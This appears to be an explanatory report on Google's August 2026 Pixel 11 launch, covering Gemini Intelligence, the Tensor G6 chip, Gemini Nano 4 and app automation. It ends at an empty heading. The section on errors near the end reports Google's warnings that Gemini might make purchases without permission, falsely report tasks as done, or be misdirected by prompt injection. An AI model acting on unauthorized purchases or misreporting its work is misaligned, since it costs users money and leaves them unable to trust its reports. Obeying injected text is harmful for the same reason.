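# Google's August 2026 Pixel launch and its Gemini Intelligence features

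## What Google launched in August 2026, and what Gemini Intelligence is

On 12 August 2026 Google announced four smartphones and a smartwatch, the Pixel Watch 5. The phones are the standard Pixel 11, the more expensive Pixel 11 Pro, the larger Pro XL and the folding Pro Fold. Google sells its own devices under the Pixel brand. The phones run Android, Google's operating system, which Samsung, Motorola and other manufacturers also use on their phones. The watch runs Wear OS, a form of Android for watches. Many of the devices' new functions are part of Gemini Intelligence, which Google had announced three months earlier as a set of AI features for high-end Android devices. Gemini is the name of both Google's family of large AI models and the assistant app that runs on them.

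The phones have new image sensors and twice the starting storage, but much of the launch focused on software. Engadget's *Google's Pixel 11 phones offer more proactive AI notifications and help* (2026) linked this emphasis to the price of memory, which had risen steeply over the previous year. Forrester analyst Andrew Cornwall also said that Google presents new software, mainly AI, as the reason to buy a new phone, in an Associated Press report published by ABC News, *Google unveils latest Pixel phones with slimmer cameras and more AI features* (2026).

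### The devices

All four phones use the Tensor G6, a chip designed by Google. *The Pixel 11 series* (Boone and Rathi, 2026) describes it as the company's fastest so far. The Pro Fold, which Savich (2026) introduced separately in *Google's most sophisticated foldable*, opens like a book and has a second screen on the outside. The watch has a Qualcomm processor and comes in two case sizes, according to *Pixel Watch 5* (Shah, 2026). The phones' screen sizes in the table come from SiliconANGLE's *Google launches five new Pixel devices, array of Gemini Intelligence features* (2026).

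| Device | Screen size | Main chip | On sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel 11 | 6.3 inches | Tensor G6 | 20 August 2026 |
| Pixel 11 Pro | 6.3 inches | Tensor G6 | 20 August 2026 |
| Pixel 11 Pro XL | 6.8 inches | Tensor G6 | 20 August 2026 |
| Pixel 11 Pro Fold | 8 inches open, 6.5 inches closed | Tensor G6 | 20 August 2026 |
| Pixel Watch 5 | 41 mm or 45 mm case | Qualcomm Snapdragon W5 Gen 2 Accelerated | 20 August 2026 |

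A sixth product, the Pixel Tag, is a stainless-steel finder tag for belongings such as keys. Its owner can locate it through Google's Find Hub network or by making its speaker play a sound. Google's *Here's your first look at the newest Pixel devices* (2026) links the phones and the watch to Gemini Intelligence but mentions no AI function in the tag.

### Language models, on-device processing and agents

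Most of the new features depend on a language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict which fragment of text is likely to come next. The model writes sentences by repeating that prediction, and further training enables it to follow instructions, summarise messages and answer questions. The Gemini models also accept images and sound, so a user can make a request with a photograph or by speaking. Because the model generates text based on probability, a fluent answer can still be wrong. In footnotes to its launch posts, Google repeatedly tells users to check responses.

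*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes models as the engine of an AI system, and a system as one or more models combined with other components, such as a user interface or content filters, in an application that people can use. The Gemini app is a system in this sense, and Gemini Nano, the small Gemini model that runs on the phone itself, is a model.

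In cloud processing, the phone sends a request over the internet to Google's servers, which run the model and send back the answer. In on-device processing, the model runs on the phone's own chip. Google's *Gemini Nano*, a page for app developers, lists the advantages of on-device processing: sensitive data stays on the phone, the feature can work without a connection, and nobody has to pay for a server to answer each request. On-device processing also avoids the wait for the network, although its speed depends on the phone's hardware.

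Gemini Nano's main disadvantage is its small size. A phone has far less memory and computing power than a data centre, so Gemini Nano is smaller than the Gemini models in the cloud, as Google noted in developer guidance from 2024. Small models can do well on narrow jobs that developers have tuned them for, but large models tend to handle broad or difficult requests better.

Some of the August features run on the device, while others rely on the internet. In *7 can't-miss updates from our Pixel 11 launch*, Zack says that on-device models dub videos live. Circle to Search, which looks up whatever the user circles on the screen, needs an internet connection. Magic Capture, a camera mode that picks the best frames from a recording, uses both on-device processing and Gemini models.

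An AI agent can take actions as well as answer questions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes agents as systems that pursue goals, often set by a user in ordinary language, using tools such as a memory, a web browser or a computer interface. If a user asks for help getting to the airport, an agent can open a ride-hailing app, enter the destination and prepare the booking, while a chatbot would only give advice.

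Gemini has been able to do this on some phones since March 2026. Android Authority reported at the time that Google does not let it press the final button to order or pay. The *Singapore Consensus* reserves the word "agent" for AI that works with little or no human oversight. Gemini on a phone is a borderline case by that standard, since Google tells users in its terms to supervise it closely and interrupt when needed. Supervision is needed because a wrong action, unlike a wrong answer that the user can ignore, may already have changed something by the time anyone notices.

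### A name for a group of features

Gemini Intelligence is an "overarching name" for a series of AI features on premium Android devices, as 9to5Google's *Gemini Intelligence brings gen UI widgets, Gboard ‘Rambler’ to Android* put it, rather than a model. The features use several different models. The first task automation, which went live in March, ran on Gemini 3, one of Google's large models, according to SamMobile (2026). The Pixel 11 phones include Gemini Nano for on-device tasks. Sign language input uses SL2T, a separate model from Google DeepMind, the company's AI research laboratory.

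Engadget calls Gemini Intelligence a "computer-use agent", meaning an AI that operates software in a person's place. The label fits app automation, in which Gemini works through another app's screens to complete a task, but not Rambler, a dictation feature that only edits text, or the information cards that appear on the screen without operating anything. Google's *3 Google updates from Galaxy Unpacked 2026* (Shroff, 2026) describes Gemini Intelligence more broadly, as a vision for technology that works proactively, which leaves open which features belong to it.

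A list of technical requirements gives the name a firmer edge. In May, as 9to5Google's *Gemini Intelligence has high Android spec requirements, likely won’t support Pixel 9* reported, Google asked for:

- a flagship chip
- at least 12 gigabytes of memory
- version 3 or later of Gemini Nano
- at least five Android upgrades over the device's life
- six years of security updates

These conditions appeared to rule out phones as recent as the Pixel 9 and Samsung's Galaxy Z Fold7, although 9to5Google cautioned that a later software update might change this. Leaks at the time suggested that the cheapest Pixel 11 would have only 8 gigabytes of memory, which would have excluded it too, but it went on sale with 12.

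Google has changed the list more than once. Li, in *Gemini Intelligence requires Gemini Nano 3, Google lists first Nano 4 phones*, noted that Google removed the Gemini Nano version from its page and then restored it in August. At the start of December, Google still required 12 gigabytes and an on-device Nano model, but again gave no version number.

### From a beta test to the Pixel 11

Task automation, the oldest part of Gemini Intelligence, predates the name. Google's *Let Gemini handle your multi-step daily tasks on Android* (2026) announced it on 25 February as a beta test for the Pixel 10, the Pixel 10 Pro and Samsung's Galaxy S26 series. A user could hold down the power button and ask Gemini to book a ride home or repeat a takeaway order. Google limited the test to selected food, grocery and ride-hailing apps. In mid-March SamMobile counted six: DoorDash, Grubhub, Lyft, Starbucks, Uber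 and Uber Eats.

Google introduced the name Gemini Intelligence on 12 May. Brooks (2026), in *A smarter, more proactive Android with Gemini Intelligence*, grouped the existing automation with several new features. Brooks promised them "in waves", first on the latest Samsung and Pixel phones in the summer, then on watches, cars, glasses and laptops later in the year.

On 22 July Google and Samsung presented the Galaxy Z Fold8 Ultra, Fold8 and Flip8, three folding phones with the first official Gemini Intelligence features. Shroff reported that automation had grown from a handful of apps to more than 40, and that it could now start from a photo or from whatever was on the screen. Google repeated the figure of 40 apps at the Pixel 11 launch three weeks later, so the expansion reached Samsung's customers before it reached buyers of the new Pixels. Android Authority's *Gemini Nano 4 is finally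 here with Samsung's latest foldables* (2026) found that these phones were also the first devices with the newest version of the on-device model.

The Pixel 11 followed on 12 August and brought Rambler and the proactive features. It is less clear which other devices the summer rollout covered. Li wrote in late August that it was not yet known whether the Pixel 10 and Galaxy S26, the two series on which automation had begun, would officially receive Gemini Intelligence. By November Google counted the S26 among the devices that had received it over the summer, according to Newsroom America's *Gemini Intelligence Expands to Motorola and Pixel 10, Adds Prompt-Built Widgets* (2026). Most likely, Google applied the name to the S26 after Li wrote, or did so without much publicity.

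On 10 November, Thirumalai (2026) announced in *Gemini Intelligence* that Gemini Intelligence was expanding to the Pixel 10 series and Motorola's Signature 27. By then, Google had also launched the Googlebook, a laptop for which Gemini Intelligence was a central selling point. Features introduced in August 2026 may therefore not be exclusive to the Pixel 11, even if Google launched them there first.

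### What Google announced in May and what it added in August

Brooks's post of 12 May contained six items:

- App automation: Gemini completes tasks in more kinds of app, and can start from a screen or a photo.
- Gemini in Chrome: the browser summarises and compares web pages, and handles chores such as booking a parking space.
- Intelligent Autofill: Android fills in forms with details from the user's connected Google apps, if the user opts in.
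- Rambler: Gboard, Google's keyboard app, turns loose speech into edited text.
- Create My Widget: the user describes a small home-screen panel in words, and Gemini builds it.
- A new visual style: animations indicate when Gemini is listening or working.

Some of these features were slow to arrive. Create My Widget was still missing when Samsung's foldables appeared in July, and Google did not begin releasing it until November. At the start of December, Google's Android site still listed Intelligent Autofill as "coming soon", more than six months after the announcement.

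The August additions to Gemini Intelligence mostly concern help that the user has not asked for:

- Cards inside apps: when a friend asks about a trip, for example, the phone shows the booking and the flight's status.
- Suggested prompts: during a chat about dinner, the phone offers a one-tap request to reserve a table.
- Suggestions to save: the phone proposes adding events to Calendar, places to Maps or membership numbers to Wallet.
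- Location-based insights, in preview: the lock screen offers information about the restaurant or other place where the user is.
- Sign-to-text: SL2T translates American Sign Language into written text.
- Writing tools: Gboard helps to draft messages in the user's own style.
- Suggestions on the watch: the Pixel Watch 5 finds a detail such as a dinner time and offers it as a reply.

Proactive Assistance, the Pixel 11 feature that offers unprompted help, was not entirely new. Li identifies it as a renamed Magic Cue, which Google introduced with the Pixel 10 and which draws suggestions from the user's own data. Google expanded the feature for the August launch.

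Google also announced AI features that its launch posts list beside Gemini Intelligence, although news reports often run the two together:

- Magic Capture: the camera records a moment and saves the best frames as photos.
- Live Translate for media: the phone dubs videos and podcasts into the user's language as they play.
- Circle to Search in the camera: the user can look up or translate something in the viewfinder without first taking a picture.
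- New health monitoring: the watch reports monthly trends, such as one for blood pressure, and can call for help in a breathing emergency.

Sood (2026), in *The Pixel 11 series is getting its own taste of Gemini Intelligence*, follows Google's division and treats Live Translate and Circle to Search as "other" Pixel AI features. The distinction matters to buyers mainly because they can't tell which features a phone has from the name "Gemini Intelligence" alone. For instance, a Samsung or Motorola phone with Gemini Intelligence may not have Magic Capture.

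### Where the performance figures come from

Most of the performance figures for these devices come from Google. Boone and Rathi write that the Tensor G6 handles on-device AI tasks up to 3.5 times faster than the previous chip, and in their footnotes they cite internal data from pre-production phones for the chip's speed figures. Shah's claim that the watch tracks routes more accurately than two rivals from Apple and Garmin also comes from an internal study. Researchers at Google DeepMind, which built SL2T, reported that model's benchmark score. An outside firm, Counterpoint Research, ranked the Pixel 11 Pro first among five phones for AI privacy, but its report was commissioned, according to a footnote.

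Such figures may well be right, but a company chooses which tests to run and which results to publish, and pre-production devices in controlled tests can behave differently from phones in daily use. The sections on each feature note which claims outsiders have tested.

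## The Tensor G6 chip and the AI model that runs on the phone

Google changed both the Pixel 11's chip and the version of Gemini Nano that runs on it. Google's headline speed figures reflect both changes, so they do not show how much faster the chip itself has become.

### What each part of the chip does

The Tensor G6 is a system-on-chip, a single component that contains several processors for different kinds of work:

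- The CPU (central processing unit) runs Android and the user's apps.
- The GPU (graphics processing unit) draws games and other graphics, repeating simple calculations for many pixels at once.
- The TPU (tensor processing unit) does the arithmetic of AI models.
- The image signal processor turns raw data from the camera sensor into photos and video.

An AI model stores what it learned in training as numbers called weights, often billions of them. To answer a request, the chip multiplies these weights by numbers that represent the user's text, sound or image, and adds the results. A CPU can do this too, but the TPU has circuits dedicated to this multiplication, as well as fast access to memory, as Android Authority's *The Tensor G6's new TPU is secretly the best Pixel 11 upgrade* (2026) explains. Pixel phones use the TPU for speech recognition, transcription, text suggestions, zoom and night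 photography.

Google published little about the chip's design at launch. Reviewers found the layout using DevCheck, an app that reports a phone's hardware. Android Authority's *Google announces Tensor G6, bringing 4K Portrait Video and more* (2026) listed seven CPU cores: one fast Arm C1-Ultra core at 4.1 gigahertz, four C1-Pro cores at 3.4 gigahertz, and two slower C1-Pro cores that save power. The Tensor G5 in the Pixel 10 had eight. Android Central's *Google Tensor G6* suggested that the TPU might occupy the missing core's space, but this is a guess. Android Authority's *Is the Pixel 11's Tensor G6 actually a good upgrade* (2026) described the PowerVR GPU as an older, fairly low-end part running at a higher clock speed.

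Google says the TPU has 50% more computing power than last year's. The TPU also has higher memory bandwidth, the rate at which it can read data from memory, but the launch coverage doesn't include a figure for the increase.

Accounts differ on whether Google has disclosed the Tensor G6's manufacturing process. At launch, TNW's *Google's new Tensor G6 brings performance, efficiency, and post-quantum security* reported that the company had published neither the process nor the core layout. A day later, Android Authority's *Google's new Pixel 11 chip might not be 2nm, after all* (2026) cited an interview with Taiwan's Central News Agency in which Google vice president Peng Yu-chun called it a 3-nanometre chip. Notebookcheck's *The 2nm Tensor G6 rumor was wrong all along* gives the process as N3P, a refined 3-nanometre process from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC.

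The two accounts are compatible because Google left the manufacturing process out of its launch material and an executive disclosed it in an interview. A year earlier, *5 reasons why Google Tensor G5 is a game-changer for Pixel* (Seed, 2025), Google's launch post for that chip, named TSMC's 3-nanometre process. Since the Tensor G5 and G6 belong to the same manufacturing generation, most of this year's gains must have come from design and software.

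### How a request reaches Gemini Nano

Android keeps a shared copy of Gemini Nano on the phone, so apps don't need their own. A system service called AICore manages the model. In a talk summarised by the conference organiser AI Engineer, Google staff compared AICore to a managed cloud service because the developer supplies the feature and its prompt, and AICore installs and runs the model.

Other companies' apps reach the model through the interfaces in Google's *Overview of the ML Kit GenAI APIs*. If a messaging app needs a summary of a group chat, for example, the request goes through these steps:

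1. The app passes the chat to the summarisation function in ML Kit, Google's toolkit for adding AI to apps.
2. AICore accepts the request only if the app is open in the foreground and has not used up its quota. There are limits on both rapid requests and battery use.
3. The phone loads Gemini Nano and, if the task needs one, an adapter, which is a small set of extra weights trained for that task.
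4. The model reads the chat. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the model can then process many tokens at once.
5. The model writes the summary one token at a time. The app can show the words as they arrive or wait for the complete text.

According to *The latest Gemini Nano with on-device ML Kit GenAI APIs* (Chang, Huang and Yan, 2025), Google uses adapters to keep the quality of each function steady across versions of the model. Google tells developers that AICore has no direct internet access and keeps no record of inputs or results.

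### Why memory limits the speed of writing

Reading and writing put different demands on the chip. When the model reads a long message, the TPU can fetch a weight from memory once and use it for many tokens, so computing power is usually the limit.

When the model writes, each new token depends on the one before it. The chip therefore has to go through the weights again for every token, and it spends much of its time waiting for memory. This sets a ceiling on the speed:

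**tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes of weights read per token**

These round numbers are illustrative, not the Pixel 11's specifications. A model with 4 billion weights, stored at 4 bits each, takes up 2 gigabytes. If the phone can read 60 gigabytes per second from memory, it can read the whole model 30 times a second, so it can generate at most 30 tokens a second.

In this example, a TPU with 50% more computing power would still be limited to 30 tokens a second. Raising the memory bandwidth by 50% would raise the limit to 45, and halving the size of the model would raise it to 60. Some software can exceed the limit by guessing several tokens ahead and checking them in a single pass, but the limit still explains why phone makers care so much about small models.

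### What Google has disclosed about the model

The Pixel 11 phones run Gemini Nano 4, which is based on Gemma 4, one of Google's open models. Anyone can download the weights of these models. According to Google (2025), the previous version of Gemini Nano shared its architecture with another open model, Gemma 3n.

Chou and Chang (2026), in *Announcing Gemma 4 in the AICore Developer Preview*, described two sizes of Gemma 4 for Android, E2B, which is faster, and E4B, which is for harder tasks. The corresponding versions of Gemini Nano are Nano 4 Fast and Nano 4 Full, according to 9to5Google's *Google previews Gemini Nano 4 for Android AICore, coming this year* (2026). Both take text, images and audio as input. Chou and Chang also promised improvements in arithmetic, reasoning about dates and times, and reading charts and handwriting.

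The names refer to an "effective" two and four billion parameters, or weights. Android Authority's *I tested Google's upcoming Gemini Nano 4* (2026) gave the file sizes as 4.2 and 5.9 gigabytes. These sizes can't go directly into the formula above, because a model may not read its whole file for every token.

Google's launch post and developer overview omit several details that would help outsiders check its claims: how many bits each weight takes up on the Pixel 11, which features use Fast and which use Full, and how many tokens per second the phone can generate. Chou and Chang mention additional optimisations that distinguish Nano 4 from Gemma 4 but do not describe them.

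The model also needs working memory. The Pixel 11 Pro starts with 12 gigabytes, down from 16 on last year's Pro. According to Google's *Pixel Performance*, only Pro phones with at least 512 gigabytes of storage have 16 gigabytes of memory, and the extra memory makes on-device AI run more easily. The cheapest Pro therefore has a faster TPU than last year's but less memory for the model and other apps to share.

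At the end of August, Google listed only seven phones with Nano 4: the four Pixel 11 models and Samsung's three new foldables. Not every phone with the model gets every feature. Android Authority's *Want Google's smartest Gemini features* (2026) noted that Samsung's phones did not support Rambler. In May, the Pixel 9 series' version of Gemini Nano seemed to exclude it from Gemini Intelligence. Google's documentation now also lists the series under version 3, so the model version no longer rules it out.

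### Testing the claim of "3.5 times faster"

Boone and Rathi claim that the Tensor G6 and the latest Gemini Nano are together "up to 3.5 times faster", with an energy saving of the same size. One of the claim's two footnotes compares the chip with the Tensor G5 "at launch" and describes an average from pre-production devices streaming YouTube over WiFi. The other only restates the comparison with the Tensor G5.

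Streaming a video mostly uses the screen, the network and the video decoder, so it is a strange test for a language model, and the YouTube footnote may belong to a different claim about battery use. On its store page about Tensor chips, Google applies the 3.5 figure to summaries of long messages and group chats, while Android Authority applied it to notification summaries and voice transcripts. None of these descriptions gives the length of the texts or the measured times.

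The TPU's extra computing power can explain only part of the 3.5-fold speedup. If computing power rose by a factor of 1.5, another factor of about 2.3 (3.5 ÷ 1.5) must have come from elsewhere. Higher bandwidth, the new model or a favourable choice of task could have contributed. Summarising suits a strong TPU because the model reads a lot of text and writes only a little.

The new model probably accounts for much of the difference. In April, Android Authority tried preview versions of Nano 4 on a Pixel 10 Pro XL, which has the older Tensor G5. The reviewer timed the responses and estimated token counts from character counts. On the same chip, Nano 4 Fast averaged 19.1 tokens a second, about twice Nano 3's 9.6. Nano 4 Full was slower than both, at 5.3.

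Multiplying this doubling by 1.5 gives a factor of 3, close to Google's figure of 3.5. But this assumes that the task benefits fully from the extra computing power, which is unlikely when memory limits the writing speed. Google also claims a larger speedup from the model than the measured one. Chou and Chang say the model is up to four times faster than previous versions, which would more than account for Google's figure without any new hardware.

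Google separated the two effects more clearly last year. Chang and colleagues measured how quickly Gemini Nano read text on different combinations of phone and model:

| Phone | Gemini Nano version | Tokens read per second |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel 9 Pro | 2 | 510 |
| Pixel 10 Pro | 2 | 610 |
| Pixel 10 Pro | 3 | 940 |

The Pixel 10 Pro's chip made the old model about 20% faster, and the new model added another 54%. Yet Seed had advertised a TPU that was up to 60% more powerful and a Gemini Nano that ran 2.6 times faster in the Pixel's screenshot and recording apps. Google ran the old model on the Pixel 10 Pro only as an experiment and may not have tuned it for the new chip. Still, the results are a reason to doubt that 50% more computing power makes a model run 50% faster. Boone and Rathi don't separate the chip's gains from the model's for the Pixel 11.

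The energy claim largely follows from the speed claim. Energy is power multiplied by time, so a task that finishes 3.5 times faster at the same power also uses 3.5 times less energy. The model may account for much of this saving too, since Chou and Chang claim that it uses up to 60% less battery, a factor of 2.5. That would leave a factor of 1.4 for the hardware and other changes, although "up to" figures from different tests allow only a rough comparison.

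Nano 4 Fast writes faster than Nano 3, but in Android Authority's test it frequently took about as long to finish because it often wrote 50% more text than the other models, and sometimes twice as much. It was more accurate than Nano 3, however. Nano 3 gave 8 as the solution to 3x + 27 = 48, while both versions of Nano 4 correctly gave 7. All three models miscounted the letter "r" in "strawberry".

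Google's figure is plausible as a best case for the whole phone, but it doesn't measure how much the Tensor G6 itself improves on the Tensor G5. The gains are likely to be smaller when the model writes long texts.

### How the chip compares with Qualcomm's and Apple's

Reviewers have independently tested the CPU and GPU, though they had to work around a block on benchmark apps in Google's Play Store. In Android Authority's *We tested the Pixel 11's Tensor G6 chip* (2026), the CPU scored about 18% higher than last year's on a single core and 21% higher on all cores. PhoneArena's *I tested the Pixel 11 Pro XL's Tensor G6* also found a CPU gain of around 20%. Peak graphics performance rose by only 7% to 10%.

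These gains leave the Pixel well behind other expensive phones. Triggs (2026), in *5 smartphones that show how far behind the Pixel 11's Tensor G6*, compared it with several rivals using Geekbench, a CPU test, and 3DMark, a graphics test:

| Rival phone | CPU, single core | CPU, all cores | Graphics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple iPhone 17 Pro | Up to 43% faster than the Pixel | Up to 35% faster | Up to 73% faster |
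| Samsung Galaxy S26 Ultra (Qualcomm chip) | 36% faster | 53% faster | 136% faster |
| Samsung Galaxy S25 FE | Pixel about 22% faster | Pixel about 5% faster | 26% faster |

The last row is perhaps the most awkward for Google, since the S25 FE is a cheaper 2025 phone with a 2024 chip. Notebookcheck reported a similar gap to the S26 Ultra in a newer version of Geekbench, in which the Ultra scored about 34% higher on a single core and 46% higher on all cores.

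The Tensor G6 holds its speed fairly well under load. It kept about 79% of its peak graphics performance through a 20-run stress test, while rivals kept between 50% and 75%. Android Authority found that the faster rivals still stayed ahead when hot, and that after a few minutes the Pixel 11's graphics performance dipped below the Pixel 10's.

None of these benchmarks measures the TPU, so they cannot be used to check Google's AI claims. They are still relevant to AI apps that do not support the TPU, because those apps run on the CPU or GPU instead.

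### Which features run on the phone

The Pixel 11 would still need Google's servers even with a much faster TPU. Android Authority notes that Gemini Intelligence does some of its processing in the cloud, and that image generation and Video Boost, which improves low-light recordings, still depend on the cloud. The table covers the main launch features and two call features that Google highlights for the new chip.

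| Feature | Where it runs | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Message and notification summaries | Phone | The task to which Google attaches its 3.5 figure |
| Scam Detection and Call Notes | Phone | Google says that call data stays on the device |
| Live Translate for videos and podcasts | Phone | On-device models dub the audio |
| Rambler | Phone | Android Authority lists it among the on-device features |
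| 120x zoom and Instant Night Sight | Phone | The TPU works with the image processor |
| Proactive Assistance | Both | Google mentions cloud models; Android Authority describes on-device processing |
| Magic Capture | Both | Google calls the processing "hybrid" |
| App automation | Both | A large Gemini model works in apps on the phone |
| Sign-to-text | At least partly in the cloud | Android Authority reported at launch that it ran entirely on the phone |
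| Circle to Search | Cloud | It needs an internet connection |

Developers outside Google can also use the phone's AI hardware. They can use ML Kit to have Gemini Nano summarise, proofread or rewrite text, describe images, or respond to prompts they write. Google also offers tools for building simple agents, in which the model calls an app's functions over several steps.

Developers who want to run a different model can use LiteRT, Google's software for running AI on devices, with the Tensor SDK, which converts models to run on the TPU. The kit is still in beta, and developers must sign up with Google to use it. Google initially offered more than 100 conventional AI models, for tasks such as image and speech recognition, and a small language model, Gemma 3 1B. In July, Google demonstrated the larger Gemma 4 E2B running offline on the Pixel 10's TPU, using it to chat, identify objects in photos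 and transcribe audio.

Google's *Tensor SDK Beta release notes* list over 30 further models, including models for face recognition, image generation and turning text into speech. Developers can now fine-tune Gemma 4 E2B and prepare it for both the Tensor G5 and the Tensor G6. The release also lets them record how much time and power a model uses on the TPU. An outside tester could use these tools to run the same model on a Pixel 10 and a Pixel 11 and measure how much of the improvement comes from the chip.

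## How Gemini carries out tasks inside other apps

Filling a shopping cart is harder for an AI model than summarising a message, because the model has to navigate another company's app and get a long series of taps right. App automation, which Google also calls screen automation or task automation, therefore relies on a large Gemini model and on Computer Control, a part of Android that lets an assistant open and operate an app.

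### From a grocery list to a delivery cart

In May, Brooks gave the example of a long grocery list in a notes app, which Gemini turns into a cart for delivery. Google's help pages, developer documents and security post together describe the task roughly as follows:

1. The user holds down the power button while the list is on the screen and asks Gemini to build the cart. Gemini starts a task only on command, according to Google's *Android’s Agentic Future*.
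2. Gemini takes the list from the screen. A photo also works. Brooks suggests photographing a travel brochure and asking for a similar tour on Expedia for six people.
3. If Gemini already has a direct connection to a suitable service, it uses that instead of the app's screens.
4. Gemini asks about anything unclear and draws up an action plan. The user may have to confirm the plan, and can change it by typing a correction.
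5. Android opens the shopping app on a virtual display, a second screen that exists only in software, so the user can go on using the phone.
6. Gemini takes a screenshot of the app, decides on an action such as a tap, carries it out and takes another screenshot. It repeats this until the cart is full.
7. Meanwhile, the user sees a notification that they can't dismiss. They can watch the app live, take control or stop the task.
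8. Gemini hands over at checkout, where the user reviews the cart and places the order. If the user abandons the order, the items may stay in the cart.

Google documents most of this directly. Its main help page for the feature, *Ask Gemini to handle your multi-step tasks in select Android apps*, covers the direct connections, the plan, the controls and the leftover items.

That Gemini takes repeated screenshots is partly an inference. Google's *Android Computer Control* describes that loop as something a phone's preinstalled assistant can do, without naming Gemini. But Siddiqui (2026) reports in *Google’s hidden list of 134 apps that support Gemini task automation* that Gemini's automation runs on Computer Control. 9to5Google's *Gemini automation on Pixel 10, S26 can book rides and place orders* says that users can see Gemini scroll, tap and type, and that the contents of the virtual screen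 go to the cloud for processing. If every step needs a round trip to a server, that would explain much of the waiting that testers complain about.

The steps for each item on the list are also inferred. For milk, Gemini presumably taps the search box, types the word, picks a product from the results and adds it to the cart. Google doesn't explain in these documents how Gemini chooses among a dozen kinds of milk, or how it checks that every item was added.

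*Gemini Can Now Book You an Uber or Order a DoorDash Meal* describes a harder task that Google executive Sameer Samat demonstrated. He started with a note listing the guests at a barbecue, including who was vegan. Gemini calculated how many hot dogs and buns to buy, and within a few minutes it had added them to a Safeway cart on DoorDash. Samat also said Gemini can keep working when an app's design changes, because it looks at the screen as a person would. Older automation scripts, which tap at fixed positions, tend to fail when a button moves.

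### Operating screens or calling functions

Google treats screen operation as a fallback for apps that don't support AppFunctions, a system that lets developers give assistants direct access to particular actions in their apps. McCullough (2026) presented both methods in *The Intelligent OS* and said that AppFunctions gives apps more control.

Google's *Overview of AppFunctions* includes an example close to the grocery task. A shopping app offers a function named "addItemsToShoppingList", which accepts a list of product names and returns the updated shopping list. The developer writes the function and describes it in ordinary language. Android adds the description to an index on the phone. When the user makes a request, the assistant searches the index, picks the function, fills in the product names and runs it. If something goes wrong, the app can return a specific error, such as an invalid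 input or an item that doesn't exist.

One call replaces a long series of taps, and the assistant can check the returned list against the user's. An assistant that operates the screen has to work out from the next screenshot whether its last tap did anything.

| | Operating the screens | Calling AppFunctions |
|---|---|---|
| Work for the developer | None | Writing, describing and maintaining each function |
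| Other requirements | An installed app that Google has approved | Android 16 or later, and an assistant with permission to call functions |
| Likely failures | A misread screen, a wrong tap, an unexpected pop-up | No suitable function, the wrong function, a wrong input |
| Sign of failure | The next screen looks wrong | The app can return an error |
| Status in 2026 | More than 40 apps by July | Private preview with Gemini in May |

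AppFunctions was already working in some apps before that preview. In February, McCullough described Gemini fetching cat pictures from Samsung's Gallery app on the Galaxy S26, and handling calendar, note and to-do apps from several manufacturers. Weinbach (2026), in *The Android Show 2026*, warned that AppFunctions would have little effect if it became one more optional tool that only some developers adopt.

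Research on phone agents offers a rough comparison of the two approaches. Much of it uses AndroidWorld, Google researchers' published set of 116 tasks in 20 Android apps. In *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (2026), agents that typed text commands instead of touching the screen completed up to 71.8% of the tasks, compared with 69.3% for the best screen-operating model run for the study itself. However, 13 of the 116 tasks were impossible without the screen.

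The top result with commands came from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. *HyMobileAgent* (2026) reports a score of only 56.0% for the same model on AndroidWorld, in a comparison of agents that work through the screen. The two teams used different set-ups, which may account for part of the 16-point gap, but the gap suggests that some models handle commands much better than pictures of buttons. Typed commands also differ from AppFunctions, which a shopping app has to offer before any assistant can call them.

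A third route, which Gemini tries first, is a direct connection to a company's servers. Google's *Connect your app to the Android intelligence system* recommends this route for developers who also want to reach other platforms. Gmail, Google Photos and some outside services, such as Spotify and Canva, connect to Gemini this way in the background. In *Gemini ran my errands on the Pixel 10*, Singh (2026) found that Google's own services worked perfectly, but that having Gemini operate the screens of outside apps was "surprisingly less frustrating" than using the outside connections.

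### From six apps to more than a hundred

The number of supported apps grew from six in March to more than 40 by July, but Google named only a few of them. In November, Siddiqui found the full list, which Google sends to Android phones from its servers. The list had 106 entries on 10 November and 114 two days later, plus 20 test entries on an experimental version of Android.

The number overstates the variety somewhat, because the list counts regional apps from the same chain separately. The eight additions in those two days included four Canadian apps and the Australian apps of McDonald's, KFC and Starbucks, although Google had not launched the feature in either country. Siddiqui also found that Gemini could not yet operate two of the listed apps, Microsoft Word and Outlook.

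Gemini can operate only the apps on the list. After Google extended automation to India, Japan and the UK in November, Gemini could order from Zomato and Blinkit in India but not from their rivals Swiggy and Zepto. Developers don't have to write any code, but Google decides which apps Gemini can operate. Google also requires phone makers to restrict Computer Control to assistants on a separate approved list.

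The same November update brought the wider range of tasks, including restaurant reservations, to the Pixel 10 series (Keverenge, 2026, *Google expands Gemini Intelligence and Proactive Gemini Actions with November Pixel Drop*). Google also limits use. In March, free users got about five requests, while subscribers to its most expensive AI plan got up to 120 a day (Android Central, *Gemini on the Pixel 10 can now handle tasks*).

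### Auto browse in Chrome

Chrome's auto browse carries out similar tasks on web pages. *Tap into the power of Gemini in Chrome on Android* (Dsilva, 2026) announced the feature for Android phones on 18 August, six days after the Pixel 11 launch. US subscribers to Google's AI Pro and AI Ultra plans can use it. Dsilva's examples include updating a recurring order and organising travel.

*Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* gives Google's most detailed instructions, which are for computers. The user describes a task, checks Gemini's plan and starts it. Gemini may then ask the user to take over for steps such as paying, accepting terms of service or creating an account. Subscribers can request 20 tasks a day with AI Pro and 200 with AI Ultra.

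Auto browse has much more freedom than app automation. Gemini chooses from a broad range of websites and can use sites where the user is already signed in. It may also share the user's personal information with them. A US subscriber whose supermarket isn't on the list of apps could try the supermarket's website instead, but would have to watch more closely which sites Gemini visits.

### The errors Google warns about

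On the help page for app automation, Google tells users that Gemini might:

- follow instructions incorrectly, or tap the wrong button or item
- complete a purchase or order something without permission
- add the wrong quantity of an item, or forget an item
- report that a task is done when it isn't, or when Gemini could have done more
- ask the user to take over a step that it can normally do itself

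Google gives almost the same list for auto browse. It also warns of prompt injection, in which hidden text in an app or website misdirects the AI. Users are responsible for whatever Gemini does during a task, including unexpected purchases, and Google advises against using automation in emergencies.

On its store page, *Task Assistance with Gemini*, Google promises that Gemini never spends money or finalises a booking until the user has reviewed the details and tapped to confirm. The help page is the better guide, since it says that Gemini "aims" to ask for confirmation and that the safeguards don't guarantee protection against all risks.

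An unfinished task that Gemini reports as done may be harder to notice than an unwanted order. A checkout page shows only the items in the cart, so a user has to compare it with the original list to find a missing one.

### What testers found

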